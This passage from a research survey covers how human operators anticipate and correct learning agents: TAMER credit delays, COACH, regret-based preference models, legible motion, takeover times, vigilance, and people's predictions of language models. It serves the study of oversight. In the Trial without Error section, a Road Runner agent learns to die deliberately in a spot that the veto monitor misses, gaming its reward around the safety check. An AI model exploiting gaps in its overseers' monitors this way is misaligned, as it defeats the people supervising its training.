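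Agents trained with TAMER learn quickly. Nine people used it to train agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game. The best automatic methods had learned nothing after 500 games, though they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

Human reaction time complicates matters when an agent acts quickly. In a driving game called Mountain Car, which Knox and Stone also used, the agent chose an action every 150 milliseconds, so it had usually moved on before the trainer could press a button. TAMER deals with this by spreading each reward over recent actions. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the trainer's response to it. An action that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₂ seconds before it receives a share of the credit equal to

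∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₂ to x = t₁

This is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. Knox and Stone always set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, because they assume no one can react faster.

Now suppose that delays are equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and that a wheeled robot is taking one action per second near a staircase. It moves forward from 0 to 1 second, which is fine, and turns left towards the stairs from 1 to 2 seconds. The trainer presses "bad" once, always because of the left turn. Which action gets the blame depends on when they press:

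| Time of press | Period that TAMER credits | Blame for moving forward | Blame for turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s (before the turn) | 0.1–0.7 s | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 s | 0.7–1.3 s | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 s | 1.0–1.6 s | 0% | 100% |

The press at 0.9 seconds is the only one that comes before the robot turns, and it produces the worst training example. If all the predictions start at zero, the robot then predicts punishment for moving forward but still predicts zero for turning left, so next time it may turn towards the stairs even earlier. Changing f would not solve the problem, because the left turn isn't yet in the record of past actions when the reward arrives.

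### Rating an announced action

Knox had seen trainers reward actions in advance during informal tests of TAMER. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, compare this to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The child has done nothing wrong yet, and the shout is a response to what the child seems to intend. They redesigned TAMER to accept such feedback:

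1. While the robot carries out one action, it speaks the name of the next one it plans to take, such as "left".
2. The trainer has four buttons. Two rate the current action as good or bad, and two rate the announced action.
3. A rating of the current action goes through the usual window of recent actions. A rating of an announced action goes through a parallel window of recent announcements, with the same allowance for delay.
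4. Each entry in the parallel window stores the planned action together with the state in which the robot predicts it will take that action.
5. The examples from both windows go into a single set of training data, from which the robot learns one function Ĥ.

In the staircase example, the robot announces "left" while it moves forward from 0 to 1 second. The trainer again presses "bad" at 0.9 seconds, but this time uses the buttons for the announced action. The credited period is still 0.1 to 0.7 seconds, and the robot was announcing the left turn throughout it, so all the blame goes to turning left in the state predicted for 1 second. The robot hasn't turned yet, so it can still choose another action, and it has learned to avoid the stairs without falling down them.

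In this example, the trainer has only one second to hear the word, imagine the result and press a button. The robot also has to forecast its own state, and if the forecast is wrong, it attaches the rating to a situation the trainer was not judging. This should rarely matter one second ahead, but it could matter more for longer plans. Knox and colleagues thought the method would extend to longer plans quite easily, by dividing the reward among all the planned steps. A spoken word probably could not convey such a plan, and some later systems use a preview instead.

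The 2012 paper presents only a prototype. Knox and colleagues had taught a humanoid robot called Nexi simple behaviours, such as facing the trainer and keeping a fixed distance, but left the comparison between training with and without feedback on intended actions to future work. That comparison does not seem to have followed. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a case study by Knox, Stone and Breazeal the next year, used ordinary TAMER and still described feedback on intended actions as preliminary work. The method is a plausible solution to a real problem, but there is no experimental evidence that it makes training faster or safer.

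The case study suggests why announcements might help with ordinary feedback too. Knox taught Nexi five behaviours, each in 5 to 27 minutes of active training. Nearly all the failed sessions resulted from a mismatch between what the trainer and the robot perceived to be happening. For example, Nexi took a moment to start moving visibly after choosing a new action, so a reward could be credited to the wrong action even when the trainer was responding to what they saw. The team dealt with this by making each action last at least 1.5 seconds. Announcing the action would have made the trainer less likely to be confused about when it began.

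### Showing trainers the agent's uncertainty

However, telling the trainer more about the agent does not always improve the training. Li and colleagues had 51 people train TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet for up to a week. Sixteen used the ordinary interface. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty, including a bar for the move it was about to make. This bar was high if the agent had not received feedback in similar positions, and the researchers hoped it would draw attention to where feedback was most needed.

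| Extra information | Amount of feedback, compared with no extra information | Lines cleared per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 927 |
| Past performance | 1.7 times | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 3.9 times | 645 |

People who saw the uncertainty chart gave almost four times as much feedback, and their agents scored about 30% lower. The differences in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in score were not, so the chart may not have lowered the scores, but it brought no benefit in proportion to the extra work.

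Li and colleagues suspect that people were trying to lower the uncertainty bar instead of improving the agent's play. Any feedback lowered it, right or wrong, because the measure depended only on how close the current position was to positions that had already received feedback. In the uncertainty group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire produced worse agents, which might mean that they were especially keen to relieve the agent's apparent confusion. But the researchers tested 24 correlations, so this one could easily be a coincidence.

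The chart also didn't show what the next move would be or whether it would be a mistake, which a trainer would need to know to give proactive feedback. A high bar meant only that the move would be made in an unfamiliar position.

### Ratings that depend on the current policy

Feedback on an action the agent has finished can still contain a forecast. A trainer who praises an action for being better than usual must have some expectation of what the agent usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people rate actions this way.

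The researchers asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants learned beforehand whether their dog was "bad" (it walked straight across the green squares), "alright" (it avoided them but took a long way round) or "good" (it took the shortest permitted route). Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, then took the long way round in the third. The researchers compared how participants rated the first step of the third round, which was the same for every dog, on a scale from −50 to 50.

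MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings follow the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the long way round is worth 6, and the shortest permitted route is worth 10.

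| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the long way round, in the illustration | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 2 = +4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise. TAMER can't explain this because it assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same reward. The advantage function explains the praise for the bad dog and the punishment of the good one, but it explains the ratings of the alright dog less well. That dog did exactly what it always did, so the advantage function predicts a rating near zero. Instead, its average rating was the lowest, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. Perhaps people were also punishing the dog for failing to improve.

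MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It uses the trainer's feedback f directly as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change, so they can stop praising an action once the agent has learned it.

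One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one demonstration, the trainer used a rapid series of presses to teach the robot to stay still, then rewarded it with a single press when it did. Because TAMER treats each reward as the true value of the action, the weaker reward lowered its estimate, and the robot moved off. The comparison helps show how the two algorithms fail, but the trainer knew both and used teaching strategies that suited COACH.

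*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Its agents learned tasks in the video game Minecraft directly from the screen image, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. The agent always took its most probable action, although the underlying theory calls for choosing actions at random in proportion to their probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues made this compromise because trainers found it hard to judge an agent whose actions varied unpredictably.

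COACH allows for the trainer's expectations about the agent but does not solve the problem of anticipatory rewards. Like TAMER, it assumes that feedback arrives late, and it assigns each rating to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. That delay was 0.2 seconds on the wheeled robot and just over a second in Minecraft. A trainer who presses "bad" before the robot turns towards the stairs would still punish it for going forward.

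### Preferences between short clips

People who compare recorded clips also have to look ahead, because a short clip usually ends before the outcome is clear. Most methods of learning from such preferences ignore this. They use the partial return model, in which the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 depends only on the rewards within the clips:

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic( sum of rewards in clip 1 − sum of rewards in clip 2 )

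The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every second it takes to reach its charging dock. In clip 1, it starts ten seconds from the dock and drives towards it for three seconds, ending seven seconds away. In clip 2, it starts seven seconds away and drives in the wrong direction for three seconds, ending ten seconds away. Almost anyone would prefer clip 1, but the partial return model predicts that people will be evenly divided, because the robot loses three points in each clip.

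A later paper by Knox and others, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proposed that people respond to regret instead. The regret of a clip is the amount by which it reduces the best total that the agent could have achieved. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − [ sum of rewards + V*(end) ]

where V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on. In clip 1, the robot could at best lose ten points from the start. It loses three during the clip and can still reach the dock with a loss of seven more, so the regret is 0. In clip 2, it could at best lose seven points from the start. It loses three and then faces a further loss of ten, so the regret is 6. The probability of preferring clip 1 is then logistic(6), or 99.8%.

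The regret model predicted real people's preferences better than partial return did, and reward functions learned with it from human preferences performed better. The paper also proves that a learner can identify the optimal policies from unlimited preferences generated by the regret model, which is not always possible with partial return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites the finding as a reason not to simulate human preferences by adding up rewards over short clips. It instead simulates comparisons of whole runs, which make it harder to tell which part of a run a person liked. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead looks for ways to get people to answer as a chosen model assumes.

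V* assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends, and recent papers question whether people make that assumption. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people may not know the optimal policy. In their model, people add the rewards in the clip to a rough estimate of how the policy they are watching would continue. For a clip of n steps, the estimate has a weight of γⁿ⁻¹, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ at 0.9, the weight is 66% for a five-step clip and 14% for a twenty-step one, so preferences depend more on the estimate when clips are short. Assmus and colleagues present this as a modelling assumption, not a finding about people.

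*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It proposes that people judge actions by what they believe the agent is capable of. In its human study, people's preferences changed significantly when researchers primed them to believe different things about an agent's abilities.

Such beliefs can strongly affect what an agent learns. Suppose one clip ends with the robot at the start of a narrow ledge, three seconds from the dock, and another ends with it on a safe route, ten seconds away. If the robot can cross the ledge reliably, it loses 3 points on the ledge and 10 on the safe route. If it falls half the time, and loses 50 points when it falls, it loses an average of 26.5 points on the ledge. A person who overrates the robot will prefer the clip that ends at the ledge, and training on that preference will teach the robot to go there even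 if it often falls.

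## Laboratory studies of how well people predict a machine's next moves

### Situation awareness

An operator can only give proactive feedback if they can foresee what the agent will do. Researchers who study pilots and air traffic controllers call this ability projection. It is the last of the three levels of situation awareness that Mica Endsley described in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). At the first level, perception, the operator of the learning car notices the parked truck and the car's speed. At the second, comprehension, they realise that the truck is in the car's lane and the car isn't slowing down. At the third, projection, they foresee that the car will hit the truck in about four seconds.

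Endsley usually measures situation awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking questions about all three levels. A projection question might be whether the car will pull out before it reaches the truck. The experimenters then compare the answers with the simulator's records. Asking people how aware they feel is easier, but it partly measures their confidence.

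Researchers who study learned policies often use a simpler test, showing someone a state and asking which action the agent will take. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use "simulatability" to mean how well a person can predict a policy's actions, and they estimate it with automatic measures because studies with people are expensive. In the human study in *ReShap* (2026), participants try to infer an agent's action from selected Atari game states and a readable version of its policy.

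These tests cover a single step, but projection may cover several seconds. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that even full access to a policy isn't enough to compute its future actions, because they depend on states that haven't occurred yet. The operator has to predict the traffic as well as the car to know whether the car will still be in its lane in four seconds.

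### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two ways a robot's movements can help people anticipate what it will do. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect robots to move efficiently. Every path has a cost C, such as its length, and its predictability is exp(−C). To define legibility, they model an observer who has watched the robot's hand move from its start S to a point Q. In a simplified form that considers only the cheapest way to finish the movement, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is

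P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp( V_G(S) − V_G(Q) − C(S→Q) )

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and V_G(X) is the cost of the cheapest path from X to G. The probability of a goal therefore rises if the hand gets much closer to it without travelling far. Legibility is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes as

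∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, when knowing the goal is most useful.

The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose two cups stand 10 centimetres apart, 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, which starts on the line midway between them. The robot's goal is the right-hand cup, and each centimetre of travel adds a penalty of 1. The robot can reach straight for the cup, or swing out so that its hand is 10 centimetres right of the midline at the halfway point.

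| Path | Probability of the right-hand cup after 10 cm of forward movement | After 20 cm | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60% | 77% | 40.3 cm |
| Swinging out | 84% | 99% | 43.0 cm |

The detour makes the goal clear much sooner. But it is 2.7 centimetres longer, so by the formula it is only 7% as predictable as the straight path.

Later work keeps this distinction. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) defines both properties in much the same way and notes that exaggerated motion can still make a robot less predictable. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legibility to single actions instead of whole paths. It compares how likely an action would be under the robot's inferred goal with how likely it would be under the goal most easily confused with it. A robot can use this comparison even when a person is also steering and the robot can't plan a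 whole path in advance.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the theory. The participants watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants rated how well the movement matched the path they had imagined. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which object was the target. This second group averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones on a score that combined speed and accuracy. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The first group rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher than the legible ones on a seven-point scale. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

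For HERB, however, the straight path was no closer to what people expected. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would have to avoid knocking over the other object with its large hand, another that it would move one joint at a time, and another that it would grasp the object from above. If people disagree this much about a single reach, an operator's first mental model of an unfamiliar robot is probably not very reliable.

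In an experiment with another 320 recruits, moderately exaggerating the robot's movement made its goal clearer, but exaggerating it more brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, extreme exaggeration made them less confident halfway through the movement and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

### How a robot's competence affects corrections

Legible motion should help an operator see sooner that a robot is heading for the wrong place. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people. Each participant supervised 64 trials of the block-placing task that the team also used to study when people step in. Without correction, the robot arm would have succeeded 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the others. The arm moved efficiently,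 legibly or in a deliberately misleading way. Participants believed it was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

| | Robot that would succeed 25% of the time | Robot that would succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11% | 3% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2% | 10% |

The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the competent robot more and so overlook its mistakes. They suggest that people instead held the competent robot to a higher standard and gave the other robot the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on accuracy, but with only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

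The error rates are low, but people waited until the movement was nearly over. When the motion was legible, the competent robot had on average 16% of its path left when people first corrected it, and the incompetent one had 4%. When the motion was efficient, the figures were 14% and 5%. By that point it is fairly easy to see which hole a robot is aiming for. For a car approaching a parked truck from sixty metres away, 16% of the path is less than ten metres, which is too short for the car to stop.

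The results also bear on whether an agent should treat silence as approval. The less competent robot would have failed 48 times and succeeded 16 times per participant. At the rates in the table, people left about 5 of those failures and 16 successes uncorrected, so roughly one in four uncorrected movements was a failure. For the competent robot, about one in a hundred was. Wang and colleagues instead report 4% for the less competent robot and 7% for the competent one, and conclude that silence is less reliable when the robot is competent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their other results, which suggest that silence is more reliable in that case.

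### Displays of planned motion

A robot can show people its plan instead of leaving them to infer it from its movements. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. They saw the plan overlaid on the real robot through a headset, on an ordinary monitor, or not at all. With the headset, accuracy was 16% higher and the task took 62% less time than with the next best method. People also rated the headset highest for helping them predict collisions (5.28), while they rated the monitor (3.38) no better than having no display (4.06).

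This is good evidence that people can read a preview, but reading it was their only task. *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) tested what people do with a preview while working alongside a robot called Baxter. People who could see what Baxter was about to do had fewer accidental collisions with it and were more likely to move a badly placed tool or piece of wood before Baxter tried to pick it up. Without the preview, people couldn't tell what Baxter would do next, and it sometimes failed to grasp the object. Moving the object first is a simple proactive intervention, although Baxter did not learn from it.

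It is less clear how much a preview needs to contain. In *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, Brooks and Szafir (2020) had 27 people use a game controller to make a robot grasp four objects. A program predicted which object the person wanted and blended its commands with theirs. One group had no display, another saw a sphere around the predicted object, and the third saw both the sphere and the program's planned path.

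| Display | Share of the movement with no human input | Rating of the robot's predictability, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 |
| Goal only | 39% | 2.3 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 |

Only the combined display differed significantly from having none. This may be because the robot sometimes has to move away from an object to reach it, which looks like a mistake to someone who sees only the goal. Strong assistance reduced workload, measured in control inputs, from 89 to 44 per grasp, whichever display people had. Usability ratings rose from 63 to 77 out of 100 with the combined display, but the difference was not significant with nine people per group.

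Brooks and Szafir interpret the larger hands-off share as greater acceptance of the program's help. It is less clear whether this is an improvement for someone supervising a learning agent, because the operator may be leaving the robot alone after checking its path or just because the display is reassuring. The displays made no significant difference to the number of failed grasps in this experiment, so they did no obvious harm.

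A preview can also interfere with the first level of awareness. In a six-person pilot study for *ReachVox* (2025), semi-transparent copies of a robot in its future poses helped people judge how much space it would need, but they also cluttered the view and hid important parts of the work area. A longer preview would presumably hide more, unless it showed only a few poses.

Engineers have used a related kind of forecast for much longer in teleoperation, the remote control of robots. When the video arrives late, an operator can't immediately see the effect of a command. William Ferrell's *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965) found that people cope by making a small movement and then waiting to see the result, so a task takes longer as the delay grows. A predictive display avoids much of the waiting by drawing a simulated robot that responds to the controls at once. In 1993, the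 German experiment ROTEX used a predictive simulation on the ground to make a robot arm on the Space Shuttle catch a floating object, despite a delay of five to seven seconds.

Predicting a robot's motion is a simpler task in teleoperation than under a learned policy, because the operator has already decided what the robot should do and the computer only has to calculate the physical result. A preview of a learning car also has to predict which actions the car's policy will produce when the traffic changes.

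### Takeover times in automated driving

An operator who foresees a mistake still has to take control in time. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers took to respond to a warning or a critical event. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the learning car travels 41 metres in 2.7 seconds, but only 18 metres in the reaction time assumed in the lead-time calculation.

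Drivers took longer to resume control if they were holding a phone or tablet, looking at another task or taking over for the first time in the experiment. They also took longer when the situation was less urgent, or when the car gave no audible or vibrating warning. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied 26 drivers in a simulator under non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and tended to take longer if they had been reading.

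Many of these experiments began timing at an explicit request to take over. Operators who give proactive feedback usually get no such request, so they also need time to notice that something is wrong. But they may already have their hands on the controls and be expecting mistakes, as the expert drivers in the HG-DAgger experiments were. Response times from drivers who had been reading probably overstate how long such operators would take.

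### Vigilance and over-trust

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes the classic experiment, in which people watched a pointer that moved one step every second and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. A policy that improves with training makes mistakes less often, so its supervisor is likely to find it harder to keep watching for them.

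People also pay less attention to a machine they have learned to rely on. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults and occasionally missed one. Participants caught far fewer of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, which suggests that they had been directing their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

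Keeping people's eyes on the road does not entirely solve this. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to react to a stationary car or a bag in its path. Twenty-one drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits or reminded them to pay attention. They apparently expected the car to deal with it. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the danger but failed to project what the car would do.

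This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that people are stricter with a competent robot. But their competent robot still tried to put a quarter of the shapes in the wrong place, whereas the automated car had given its drivers almost no reason to doubt it. People may watch a good machine closely as long as it keeps making mistakes, and stop when mistakes become very rare. This is only a guess, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. A direct test would vary one robot's failure rate from, say, 25% down to 1%.

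### Predicting learned policies and language models

A machine that behaves oddly only in unfamiliar situations is particularly hard to predict. Accurate explanations might help. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 29 people part of a simulated search-and-rescue mission and asked them to predict the agent's next move, before and after reading an explanation of its behaviour. The researchers produced their own explanations by giving a language model the relevant branch of a decision tree trained to imitate the agent.

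The odds of a correct prediction were four times as high with these explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations from a language model that had only examples of the agent's behaviour. This suggests that the second kind of explanation made predictions worse than no explanation did. When a situation was ambiguous, the language model tended to describe the agent as trying to rescue victims as soon as possible, even if it was exploring first. Participants could not reliably pick out false statements in the explanations. The agents followed simple hand-written rules, so a neural network could be harder to explain.

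When people have to predict a language model's choices without an explanation, they seem to go by what they would choose themselves. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make a series of economic decisions, then offered a bonus for predicting what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf.

| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
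|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a risky gamble, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In every decision where the comparison was possible, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o. When one participant gave the stranger ten tokens more than another did, the more generous one also predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Participants with more experience of AI did no better. A separate group of 300 people predicted other people's choices considerably more accurately than the first group predicted GPT-4o's.

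Such mistakes can make a better AI more harmful to its users. He and colleagues show this with a theoretical model in which a user's loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose someone loses 2 points by making a decision alone, while the AI's choice is off by 10 units. If they perceive only 15% of that error, which is typical of the experiment, they expect to lose 1.5² = 2.25 points by delegating, so they decide alone and lose 2. A new version of the AI is off by only 6 units. They now expect to lose 0.9² = 0.81 points by delegating, so they delegate and actually lose 36.

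Operators also have to judge from past successes where an agent is likely to succeed next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of how people do this. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on the responses and used it to estimate how people would judge eight real models.

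They scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's performance by averaging

y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

and rescaling the result to lie between 0 and 1. Here b is a person's belief that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much more weight wrong answers get. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight, at 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, at 0.379, while a much weaker model called Alpaca had the best, at 0.392.

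Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence, but the gap at the 99% threshold is very small. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong, so a score of 0.379 means that people would put the chance of a correct answer on those questions at about 62%, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. The more important finding is probably that people would overestimate all eight models on the questions that the models get wrong.

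*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found a similar tendency. People expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. This assumption may be less mistaken for newer models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a statistical model to predict some of a language model's decisions from its other responses. More capable language models behaved more consistently across settings and were easier to predict. People may not find them easier to predict, though, because people may not draw the same inferences as a statistical model.

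A model's own explanations seem to increase people's confidence more than their accuracy. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered version. Their accuracy was 61% without an explanation and 63% with one, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. They did well when the alteration was minor, perhaps because they could assume that the answer would stay the same. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, they did worse than random guessing, with 36% accuracy without an explanation and 40% with one. GPT-4 is an old model, and there is little comparable evidence on how well people predict current ones.

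Even accurate predictions may not lead to good interventions. If an agent succeeds in 95 runs out of 100, someone who always predicts success will be right 95% of the time and prevent none of the failures. Participants in the experiments with language models also made predictions when told to and were not asked to act on them. An operator has to notice the risk unprompted, decide whether it justifies stepping in and do something better than the agent would have done. Baxter's coworkers did all of this when they moved a tool into place, but the correction was easy and they could see what the robot was planning.

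## Training experiments in simulators

Simulators remove some of these difficulties. Researchers can slow an agent down to give a person time to think, and its crashes hurt no one. Researchers can also train many agents in different ways and test each one without a supervisor, which shows whether the feedback had a lasting effect.

### Vetoing actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to train reinforcement learning agents to play Atari games without a single catastrophic mistake during training. At each step, a person saw the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action was unacceptable, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its usual reward. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network called the Blocker to imitate the person's vetoes. The Blocker then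 supervised the agent for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

The researchers picked one kind of catastrophe for each game. Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 of them per game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
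| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to go to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the coyote to kill it there. The Blocker did not classify this as dangerous. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

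Agents trained with vetoes were still unsafe without supervision. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still occasionally forgot what it had learned about the forbidden zone. The probability it assigned to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 30%. Agents that received large penalties but no vetoes kept causing catastrophes in every game.

The supervisors, two of the researchers, also had an easy job. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the supervisors never had to look far ahead. In Pong, by contrast, a player can lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and a veto just before losing the point comes too late.

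Even so, the method takes a lot of labour. The time a person spends supervising is

t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic action. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent is therefore more expensive to supervise in this way, because the person has to sit through more safe behaviour for each useful example.

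Later systems automate more of the supervisor's work. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to take over from a robot, what to do and when to hand back control. A person remains only as a backup.

### How Predictive Preference Learning works

Another way to save labour is to get more training out of each human judgement. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the method that Cai and colleagues developed, does this by applying one takeover to several forecast states. They tested it mainly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator in which a car has to reach its destination through heavy traffic. The policy receives 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings, and it sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second. PPL works as follows:

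1. Once a second, the policy proposes an action. A predictor calculates where the car would be over the next H = 10 steps if it kept repeating that action.
2. A screen shows the forecast path as a line of dots.
3. If the operator expects a failure, they take over with a games controller. Otherwise the policy keeps driving.
4. At every step of a takeover, the software stores the operator's action, a_h, and works out what the policy would have done instead, a_n. It then forecasts the next L states that would follow from repeating a_n.
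5. The software creates a preference pair, "a_h is better than a_n", for the current state and for each of the L forecast states.
6. The policy trains on the stored data while the driving continues.

The preview horizon H determines how much the operator can see. A separate setting, the preference horizon L, determines how far ahead the software copies the operator's judgement. In the driving experiments, L was 4.

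The preview covers only one second, but an operator needs 2.3 seconds of warning to brake for the parked truck. Steering around the truck takes less room than braking, and the participants could see the road as well as the dots, but some of the anticipation must have come from the operators themselves.

The preview also shows only what would happen if the car repeated one action for a second, whereas the policy chooses a new action at every step, so the car may take a different path. If the policy is about to steer around the truck in half a second, the dots still run straight into the truck, and an operator who trusts them will take over unnecessarily.

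### One takeover, step by step

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, so it covers 1.5 metres per step. The truck is 15 metres ahead and the policy proposes to go straight on. The dots reach the truck, and the operator, whom we can imagine to have instant reactions, steers left. With L = 4, the first step of the takeover produces these training examples:

| Distance to the truck | Is the state real? | Example for cloning | Preference pair |
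|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Yes | Steer left | Left is better than straight on |
| 13.5 m | Forecast | None | Left is better than straight on |
| 12 m | Forecast | None | Left is better than straight on |
| 10.5 m | Forecast | None | Left is better than straight on |
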